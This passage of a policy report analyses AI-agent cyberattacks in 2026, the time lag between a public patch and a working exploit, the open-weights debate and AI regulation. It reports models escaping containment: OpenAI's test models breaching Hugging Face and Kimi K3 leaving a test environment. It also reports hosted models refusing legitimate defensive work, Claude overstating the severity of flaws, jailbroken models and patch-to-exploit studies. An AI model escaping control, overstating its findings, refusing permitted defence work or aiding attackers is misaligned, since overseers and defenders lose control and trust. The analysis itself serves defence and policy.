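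Some support came later from Greece. The head of its cybersecurity authority confirmed that a known Chinese group was behind an attack on the foreign ministry, and Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* connects that attack to a Greek intrusion described in CrowdStrike's report, although CrowdStrike doesn't name the agency. In that intrusion, the operator gave an AI agent data that had leaked from the agency in 2022, including digital keys that apparently nobody had replaced. A person working without the agent might also have got in with the same data, but more slowly.

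Cairn is another free harness. A researcher at the security company NorForge found a Chinese-speaking hacker's copy exposed on the internet and watched its agents break into the websites of more than 100 companies. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* reports that Reuters identified the victims and that several of them acknowledged an incident. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites and used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 per successful break-in. The hacker appeared to use both DeepSeek and Claude Code. This doesn't prove that Claude took part, because Claude Code can also run other developers' models.

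| Attack | Who confirmed it | Model | Did the attacker need a less careful developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude | No |
| Four groups, May to August 2026 | CrowdStrike | Mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | Probably not |
| Planned zero-day attack, reported May 2026 | Google | Not named | Unknown |
| South Korean finance | The institutions and CrowdStrike | Mainly DeepSeek; accounts differ on the others | Unclear, since the flaws were simple |
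| Vapor Panda | CrowdStrike, with partial support from Greece | Mainly DeepSeek | Unclear, since the group was already skilled |
| Cairn | NorForge, Reuters and some victims | Apparently DeepSeek and Claude Code | Unclear |
| ConnectWise | Microsoft and ConnectWise | Not named | Unknown |

The last row is the best-known ARTEX case. Microsoft blames Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, for a compromise of ConnectWise's cloud backup service. The group then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of the service's customers. Most of its attempts failed, but it gained privileged access at "many organizations", sometimes in under three hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026). Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that by late November Microsoft had linked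 ARTEX to six groups, some of them Chinese or North Korean state hackers. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* also reports attacks on the European Commission and three US intelligence agencies in which the attackers apparently used ARTEX. Because the models are not named, these cases are better evidence about free harnesses than about model developers.

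### Private copies or hosted ones?

The attackers may have run DeepSeek's models themselves or used a hosted service. If they used DeepSeek's own service, the company's monitoring failed, and its decision to publish the weights was not to blame.

The evidence is mixed. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says that Vapor Panda may have run models on its own machines to save money. Vehent cites a Google finding that one China-linked group installed open-weight models inside cloud systems it had already broken into, which gave it powerful hardware at the victim's expense. But Amazon's decoy servers, which imitate AI services, recorded ARTEX agents in a large operation to steal the keys that customers use to pay for hosted models. The attackers then used the stolen keys to pay for the search for more. They were using hosted models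 under other people's names, which a host can still detect and shut off.

Which provider's AI model an attacker uses may make little difference to defenders, because ARTEX lets the attacker switch between providers. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) reports Microsoft's warning that no single provider's safeguards limit ARTEX's use and no single company can detect that use from its own data.

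### Are there more attacks?

CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month had ended. Part of this increase may come from better detection, since investigators had only just learned to recognise ARTEX. But better detection is unlikely to explain all of a near-tripling in one month, and the increase is consistent with Microsoft's and Google's accounts of the same weeks.

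Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google figures showing that attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities between January and August 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. Google thinks N-days (vulnerabilities that are already publicly known) account for most of the growth and says it is "possible" that attackers are using AI to turn patches into exploits faster. The data end in August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so that model can't have caused the increase. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models were available for part of the period, as were Claude and GPT.

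Even then, attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Monthly disclosures had doubled since January, growing much faster than exploitation.

### Black October

Many of those who called the month "Black October" were referring to newly disclosed flaws, not attacks. Most of the disclosures came between 20 and 22 October. Browser makers received a list of dangerously weak encryption keys that an Indian authority had issued. PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, turned out to have two flaws that could let a stranger take over a server. GitLab, which makes a tool for software developers, and Oracle, which maintains Java, both fixed flaws rated above nine out of ten for severity.

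Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that the security firm Calif found the PHP flaws with OpenAI's models, as part of an OpenAI programme to repair open-source software, and that Google's security company Wiz found them with Google's models. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* says that AI probably uncovered the GitLab and Java flaws as well, and "possibly" the weak keys. Where AI's role is established, then, defenders were using closed models as the developers intended.

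People made the PHP problem worse. The maintainers had given about 18 hours' notice of the patch so that website owners could prepare. An accidentally released video then let others use AI to reconstruct the flaw, and a security company published its fix six hours early. Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*, though most may have failed. CrowdStrike judged in one post that obstacles would probably limit immediate widespread exploitation. Six days later, it published *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026).

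The label also covered real intrusions, including the ARTEX and Cairn campaigns, and some events that had little to do with October. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) describes an online discussion of the month's events and mentions a compromise of the backup program AOMEI Backupper from between April and July.

After an attack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Iran had used "a Chinese model" and that such models lack guardrails. He offered no evidence for the link, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), and Chinese state media denied it. Researchers at the security company Claroty showed that they could use AI to build exploits for the same refrigeration systems in 28 minutes, for about $6. AI could therefore have played a part in the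 attack, but nobody had publicly confirmed that it did when the Center for AI Safety's newsletter was published.

### What else an attacker needs

An exploit is of little use to an attacker unless they can also reach a target, stay unnoticed long enough and profit from the result. AI agents have reduced the effort for some of these steps much more than for others.

AI tools have helped attackers most with choosing targets. The Cairn hacker could afford to fail at more than 1,000 websites because each attempt cost a few dollars. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a human intruder typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Attackers who used to pick a few promising victims can now try hundreds and continue with the attacks that work.

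How an attacker delivers an exploit depends on the flaw. An attacker can send an exploit for a PHP server straight to the server. Lambert points out that a browser exploit, such as one that Epoch AI built for Firefox with GLM-5.3, works only if a victim opens the attacker's page. The suspected AI-built zero-day that Google reported bypassed the second step of a login, so the criminal still needed a valid password. Attackers who already have passwords or keys may not need an exploit, which is one reason that better tools for building exploits have played such a small part in recorded attacks.

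These tools are still weak at avoiding detection. Storm-0940's agents produced 2,900 failed logins a minute at their peak, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that such frameworks "trade stealth for speed", though it warns that later ones may be quieter. Detection protects a target only if somebody reacts in time, and in one case Microsoft described, an agent went from searching public code for passwords to taking data from a cloud vault in five minutes. The South Korean attacker's requests also looked individually like ordinary customer traffic.

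The need to collect payment limits criminals but not spies. A ransomware gang has to negotiate with its victims and launder the money, and specialists sell help with both. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of this criminal economy, and that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. The theft of AI keys is an early example, because the thieves could use the keys immediately without finding a buyer or persuading a victim to pay.

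A better exploit builder helps attackers more when the later steps of an attack stop a fixed share of break-ins than when attackers can follow up on only a fixed number. As a hypothetical example, suppose defenders catch 80% of break-ins, however many there are. An attacker who breaks into 50 companies instead of 10 then keeps 10 footholds instead of 2. But if a gang can handle only two extortion cases a month, the other eight footholds bring in little extra money unless it sells them or picks the richest victims. Easier exploit building therefore probably helps a spy agency with many analysts more than a small gang with one negotiator.

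### Acceleration or step change?

Lambert and Anthropic disagree about how much harm to expect from an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. In early October Lambert wrote that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected incidents to increase, but as "an acceleration" rather than "a step change in risk". He pointed out that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month with little sign of change.

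Anthropic warned in April that the fallout from the spread of such models could be "severe" for economies, public safety and national security. After the PHP disclosures, its deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, predicted a "tsunami of vulnerabilities" and too little time to patch critical infrastructure, according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026).

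On 30 October Lambert said he still largely stood by his argument but was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what he now called a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability. He distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down.

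If Lambert is right, attackers will do more of what they already did, and the burden will fall mainly on companies, which will have to patch faster and clean up more break-ins. Anthropic's warning implies something worse, such as attackers using new exploits against essential services faster than anyone can repair them. But the phrase "could be severe" is hard to prove wrong, and a large enough acceleration of existing kinds of attacks might also be severe.

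So far the record seems closer to Lambert's prediction. Microsoft says that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques, and investigators have not traced a zero-day exploit to an open-weight model in any of the confirmed cases above. But most of these attackers used cheap DeepSeek models that are weaker than Mythos Preview, so the cases are poor evidence of what attackers could do with a model as strong as Mythos Preview. They do show that models much weaker than the best can still be useful to attackers.

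The people behind the attacks may also be changing. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* quotes a Google analyst who called Vapor Panda's campaign a warning shot from unskilled hackers, although CrowdStrike considers the group sophisticated. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says criminals with few resources are now carrying out complex attacks that were previously only theoretical. If that is right, agents have given some people new abilities, and Lambert's "acceleration" describes the total number of attacks better than those attackers.

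It is also early to judge, because attacks can go unconfirmed for years. Salt Typhoon, one of the Chinese groups that now use ARTEX, had apparently been active against American telecommunications companies for more than two years when the White House confirmed the break-ins in December 2024. By the end of November 2026, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about three months.

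## Does wider access help defenders more than attackers?

Defenders download open-weight models too. In July 2026 Hugging Face used one to investigate a break-in after commercial models had refused the work. Wider access helps organisations that can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but it may harm those that wait months for somebody else's update, because attackers can use the same models to turn published fixes into exploits.

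### The case for open weights

No laboratory can vet everyone who has something to defend. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200, with newer members from more than 15 countries. Even the thousands of people OpenAI accepts are a small share of those who protect the systems of the world's hospitals, banks, town councils and software firms. Many of these organisations also depend on programs that nobody else uses, and whoever checks those programs for flaws needs access to a capable model.

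Privacy is another reason to want a downloadable model. The records of a break-in can contain passwords and customer details, and a company may not want to share its source code. A company that runs its own copy of a model can keep all of this on its own computers instead of sending it to the developer or another host.

Defenders also keep access to a model they have downloaded, whereas all of Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at once in June. Critics of open weights worry that nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, but this is an advantage for a hospital in the middle of an attack.

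Hosted models may also refuse urgent work, and these refusals hinder people who follow the rules more than attackers, who have ways around them. Krell, a security practitioner at Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, for defensive work because safeguards in newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis of exploit code.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has a more general reason to want defenders to have capable models. Defenders have to find every flaw, while an attacker needs only one and can justify spending months of expert work to find it. If a model can cheaply find every flaw that a human expert could, the attacker's advantage shrinks. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* predicts that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla was using Mythos Preview, a restricted model, so its experience supports open access only if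 open-weight models can do similar work for people without access to Mythos Preview.

The security company Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for security work at close to the level of the best closed models. In the same article, a consultant at GuidePoint Security said that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak.

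### What Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2

The intruder got in through Hugging Face's dataset-processing system, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts.

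Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort real alarms from noise, caught the break-in. Its staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. When commercial models refused to help, they ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

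Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to detect the attack as well as to analyze it afterwards. In its own account, Hugging Face credits the model only with the analysis. The difference matters for the argument about access because reading logs takes much less hacking ability than building an exploit.

When Hugging Face published its account of the attack on 16 July, it didn't know which model the attacker had used. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the attack had come from its own models, which it had been testing. A closed laboratory had failed to contain its models, and an open-weight model helped the victim clean up. This makes open weights look good, but the case is weaker evidence than it looks for publishing models that are better at attacking. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted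 models". It advised other defenders to choose and test a model they could run themselves before they needed it. A vetted account with looser filters might have solved the problem of refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its logs outside the company.

According to The Next Web, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His argument has some merit, since other companies can copy Hugging Face's method of analysing logs at little cost. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls the claim overstated. He says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", and that a hospital cannot change its tactics as fast as a ransomware crew, which can do so in a week.

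Delangue has a commercial interest in the answer because his company hosts open-weight models. Neither man offered a measurement. The best available evidence is what defenders fixed once they had better tools than most attackers.

### What defenders did with the head start

Open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in AISI's tests, and Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders use such a delay to find vulnerabilities. On 22 May, six weeks after the project's launch, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, one of the partners, had found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity.

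Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. Its figures for confirmed and fixed flaws come from a separate scan it ran with Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Anthropic's open-source scan, 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
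| Confirmed as real and that severe | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that Anthropic reported without a human check, at the maintainers' request. Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. The Cloud Security Alliance puts the figure at under 1% of everything found, but it treats the open-source reports as part of the partners' 10,000. By its own numbers, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws of every severity reported to them, or 6%.

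Six weeks is early, as Anthropic pointed out. Researchers usually give software makers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

Little had changed by about the end of August. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger. By then Anthropic had 26,153 findings and had reported roughly 2,500 of them to maintainers. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Depending on which number is right, maintainers had fixed 8% or 17% of the reported findings, and less than 2% of all findings.

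Garrity also found that Claude had exaggerated how serious the flaws were. Among the flaws with ratings from both Claude and the maintainers in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. He doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the checked findings are real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones. His doubt seems too harsh, because withdrawing a mistaken report takes less time than repairing a real flaw, and more than 2,000 reports were still open.

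In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier complained in general terms that "something fishy" was going on with the data and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, but the secrecy means outsiders can't check most of the count.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at about the time of Garrity's comparison. The model built exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic was then still withholding around nine-tenths of the flaws it had found in open-source software. Nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 could find the same flaws, but defenders' head start was too short to fix them.

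Some defenders used the time much better. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox vulnerabilities in April, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). AI found 271 of them, and Mozilla rated 180 of those high severity, meaning an attacker could exploit them if a user merely visited a malicious page.

In the first three weeks of Claude Security, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says they did better than open-source projects because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. This may be the strongest evidence for wide access in general, though it comes from a hosted model with its safeguards on.

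### Why fixing is slower than finding

Before Anthropic reports a flaw, it or an outside firm reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report. The maintainer then has to understand the report, design a patch, make sure it breaks nothing else and release it. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to slow down.

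The delays create more work because, while findings wait for review, more people will find the same flaws and send duplicate reports to the same volunteers. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already fixed by the time Anthropic reported them.

Besides its model credits for Glasswing, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The donations can pay for people, who are now in much shorter supply than the model time that credits buy.

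Models can also do some of the repair work. OpenAI sent Linux maintainers candidate patches with its reports of 304 critical kernel flaws, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. It also sent proposed fixes for 81 new flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla began shipping repairs soon afterwards. A human still has to decide whether a patch is safe to release, but may not have to write it from scratch.

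Those 81 flaws count against Mozilla's prediction of a decisive win. Mozilla had already searched Firefox with several generations of leading models, and it rated all 81 critical. It seems more likely that each stronger model will find another batch, at least for a while, than that GPT-6 Cyber found the last of them. An attacker may be the first to run one of those stronger models on the code.

Developers can sometimes avoid this race. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how outside researchers had repeatedly used the same kind of trick to escape Firefox's sandbox. Mozilla changed the design to block the trick itself instead of repairing each case, and the models failed when they later tried it.

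### How a fix helps an attacker

In an open-source project, the patch gap can open before there is any update to install, because anyone can see a fix as soon as it is added to the public code. An attacker can work out the flaw from the fix, build an exploit, and use it on machines still running the old version.

The owner can shorten only part of this gap. In the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues examined, the median time from the public code change to the release was 19 days, so even an owner who installs every update within the hour is exposed for that long. Hints can also be enough for an attacker, as the leaked details of October's PHP flaws showed.

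Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of the 18 Firefox patches in that study, and Claude Opus 4.8, with its safeguards off, built two. Each model received the code change and a severity rating, but not the original bug report. Mythos Preview took about 12 hours to build all eight exploits and finished the first one 18 days before Mozilla shipped the fix. The test used only Firefox's JavaScript engine, so an attacker targeting the full browser would also have had to escape the sandbox.

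The researchers then tried 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to work from compiled programs. Mythos Preview still built eight complete exploit chains, which cost about $2,000 each and gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. An attacker would already need access to the computer to use one, so these exploits would help someone extend a break-in rather than begin one.

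Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". An administrator who delays patches because of reassuring ratings may therefore be delaying the wrong ones. Windows Autopatch, a fairly fast update service, takes about a week to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight chains before the first of those machines received the patch.

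In June, only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, but by October anyone with enough computing power could do something similar. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the public information an attacker would have had on the day of each Firefox release. For about $1,000 in computing costs, the model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer, including saved passwords, without the visitor clicking anything.

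Mozilla describes its security fixes in the code as ordinary improvements so that they don't attract attention. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 recognised these fixes and chose which flaws to combine, with no help after the first instruction. Its attacks succeeded against all six software versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, and each took 12 to 48 hours to build.

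The published fixes were only part of each attack, though. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) explains that GLM-5.3 also needed an unpublished flaw to get out of the sandbox, and that it rediscovered this flaw every time. This makes the study weaker evidence about the patch gap alone, since even an immediate update would not have closed the unpublished flaw. It is also worrying that an open-weight model found and used a zero-day in a browser with 200 million users. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it.

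The same approach failed against Chrome, even after the researchers spent about $100,000. The result depended heavily on the choice of browser, though a stronger model might succeed against Chrome.

Mozilla had already begun releasing small updates roughly weekly instead of roughly monthly. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla announced on 29 October that it would also try to avoid publishing certain fixes at the same time. An attacker who learns from one fix how to take over a web page's process would then have to find a way out of the sandbox on their own. But holding back a fix leaves its flaw open for longer.

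### An example with numbers

Suppose an attacker needs one day to build an exploit from a fix, and half of all machines have installed the fix after 14 days. Suppose also that half of the remaining machines install it in every further 14 days. If E is the number of days the attacker needs and H is the number of days in which half the machines update, the share still exposed on day t is 2^(−t/H). The average machine is then open to a working exploit for this many days:

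(H / ln 2) × 2^(−E/H)

| Days to build the exploit (E) | Days until half have updated (H) | Machines still exposed when the exploit is ready | Average days exposed per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 95% | 19.2 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 98% | 19.7 |
| 1 | 7 | 91% | 9.1 |
| 30 | 14 | 23% | 4.6 |

Cutting the attacker's time from a day to half a day raises the exposure by less than 3%, while owners updating twice as fast reduces it by more than half. So once exploits take only a day, even faster models add little to this particular danger, which depends almost entirely on how quickly people update.

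The last row shows the earlier situation, when an exploit took a month to build and more than three quarters of the machines had the fix before anyone could attack them. Cutting the build time from a month to a day makes the average exposure about four times as long.

This change raises average exposure from half a day to about nine days for a group in which half the machines update within a week. For a group in which half update within 90 days, exposure rises from 103 days to 129. The faster group loses most of its near-complete protection, but the slower group gains more days of exposure and already had far more.

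Attackers ignore most machines, so an exposed machine may never be broken into. The example also assumes that everybody updates eventually, but a device that never gets the fix stays exposed.

### Who gains and who may lose

Mozilla is close to the ideal beneficiary of wider access because it owns its code, pays engineers to repair it and can send an update to every user. A stronger model lets it remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have found, though attackers can also study each repair. Companies that repair their own software are in a similar position, and so are those whose security staff can run a model on their logs, as Hugging Face did.

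Papadatos's reply to Delangue is most convincing for devices that their owners can't repair. A hospital, for example, usually can't fix the software in its scanners. Xiao and colleagues list medical devices among the systems that have suffered most from N-days, along with industrial controls and internet-connected gadgets. The manufacturer of such a system may control its software, and the owner may be able to shut it down only during fixed maintenance periods. If a hospital learns of a flaw in a device through GLM-5.3, it can reduce the danger only by disconnecting the device or isolating it from the rest of the network, while an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it at once.

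Old devices whose makers no longer publish updates may be even more exposed. A fix for a newer product can reveal a flaw that also exists in the old devices, which will never get the fix.

Small firms are harder to classify. A shop that keeps its records in a well-run online service and has automatic updates on its laptops may patch faster than a large hospital. A small manufacturer with one part-time technician and a twenty-year-old control system won't, and it probably has no one who could use an open-weight model for defence.

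Keeping weights private would not fully protect organizations that are slow to install fixes. Glasswing's members also publish fixes, and an attacker can learn from each one, even working by hand. Open weights mainly increase the number of people who can do this quickly and cheaply.

How much a release helps attackers or defenders depends on the model. GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 mainly in building exploits. That can help defenders who search their own code for vulnerabilities, but an organisation that mainly needs help reading its logs could already get that help from GLM-5.2.

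## Which rules and technical measures could narrow the differences?

A foreign company that publishes a powerful model's weights can avoid most of the rules that governments had adopted by December 2026. The European Union's AI Act covers such companies, but GLM-5.3 may fall below its automatic threshold. US federal programmes are voluntary and mainly involve closed laboratories that already restrict their strongest hacking models. Methods that make published weights harder to misuse have worked better for biology than they are likely to for hacking. Faster patching helps defenders regardless of which model an attacker uses.

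### Testing by the US government

CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners, Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on versions with weaker safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that CAISI has no permanent legal standing.

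The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), of 2 June, set up a second programme, which concentrates on hacking. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may choose those partners together with the government. The order rules out a mandatory licence. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without an existing legal power or a new law from Congress.

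The White House finalised the details of its framework for testing AI models in August but kept them private, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported a month later. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the document explicitly states that it does not restrict open models after their release. A week later, the White House was reportedly preparing to include them, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things the public did not know.

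CAISI can test an open-weight model without its developer's help, as it did with GLM-5.2, but only after the model is published, when the developer can no longer withdraw it. Testing a closed model before release can still lead to stronger filters or a delay.

The government has also used more forceful methods, which affected closed laboratories. A June directive banning use by foreigners led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the ban "chaotic". Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this decision to pressure from the administration. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only.

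If so, the US has put the most pressure on companies that were already among the more careful, which widens the difference between them and the rest. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the review should cover both groups, partly because Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

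### The White House accord

On 29 September, six American companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour such as hacking, and to have an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee check that their controls work. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes these commitments as voluntary. The accord says only that it may make sense to turn them into law "over time".

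The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. It is therefore too early for evidence that the accord changes anything.

No Chinese developer signed. Several signatories, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, have published model weights, but they cannot monitor copies that others run. An audit could still be useful if it examined how a company decides whether to publish weights.

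The accord might indirectly affect companies that did not sign it. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says that voluntary commitments can shape what people later regard as reasonable conduct, even for non-signers. An American host that offered a strong hacking model without monitoring might then find it harder to defend itself in court. The signatories also face a legal risk because they plan to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

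### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is binding and places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test their models (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork but not from these duties. Foreign companies have the same duties if they supply their models in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, though this would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

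The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. A common estimate of this number is:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Z.ai said that GLM-5, an earlier model of about the same size as GLM-5.3, used 40 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. These figures imply about 6.8 × 10²⁴ training calculations, roughly two thirds of the threshold. GLM-5.3 could be above or below the threshold, because its post-training also counts and Z.ai may have trained its base model on more text. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, for instance because of its abilities. It would need to do so to cover some cyber-capable models, since post-training can greatly improve hacking ability with much less computing power than training a new base model requires.

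People who remove a model's refusals will usually also fall outside the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model counts as its new developer only if the change took more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply and lists hacking among the risks they should assess. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that the code recommends the same core safety measures before release for open-weight and closed developers. Because open-weight developers can't easily monitor misuse after release, the code emphasises earlier safeguards and clear warnings to users.

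Mistral had reportedly committed to the code by July 2025, yet it ranked last of nine developers for hacking safety in September 2026. That ranking is a bad sign, but it is a weak test of the law because the Commission had only just gained its powers and some of Mistral's models may not count as systemic risks.

### State laws and Chinese rules

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ calculations, about fifteen times the estimate for GLM-5. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. They can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

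The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow for hacking. It covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if the attack causes more than $1 billion in damage or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A break-in in which a criminal directs the model would usually fall outside this definition, whatever the damage.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers. It requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 adds safety audits, which could reveal whether a company follows its published framework. The federal government may override these laws. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes that President Trump has issued orders that attempt to limit state AI laws, while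 Congress has passed no comprehensive law. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require internal risk management and outside evaluations.

China has the most direct power over Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Its 2023 rules for generative AI services cover both open-weight and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber misuse, according to The Next Web. Xi Jinping has backed open weights while calling for human control over AI.

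China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities address the problem more directly. They prohibit publishing tools made specifically to exploit flaws in ways that endanger networks. ARTEX might meet that description, but a general model such as GLM-5.3, which people also use to write ordinary software, probably doesn't.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Main requirement | Who escapes it | Evidence so far |
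|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing before release | Nobody formally | Early government access to the strongest models | Reportedly open-weight developers | Many tests, but no public measure of misuse prevented |
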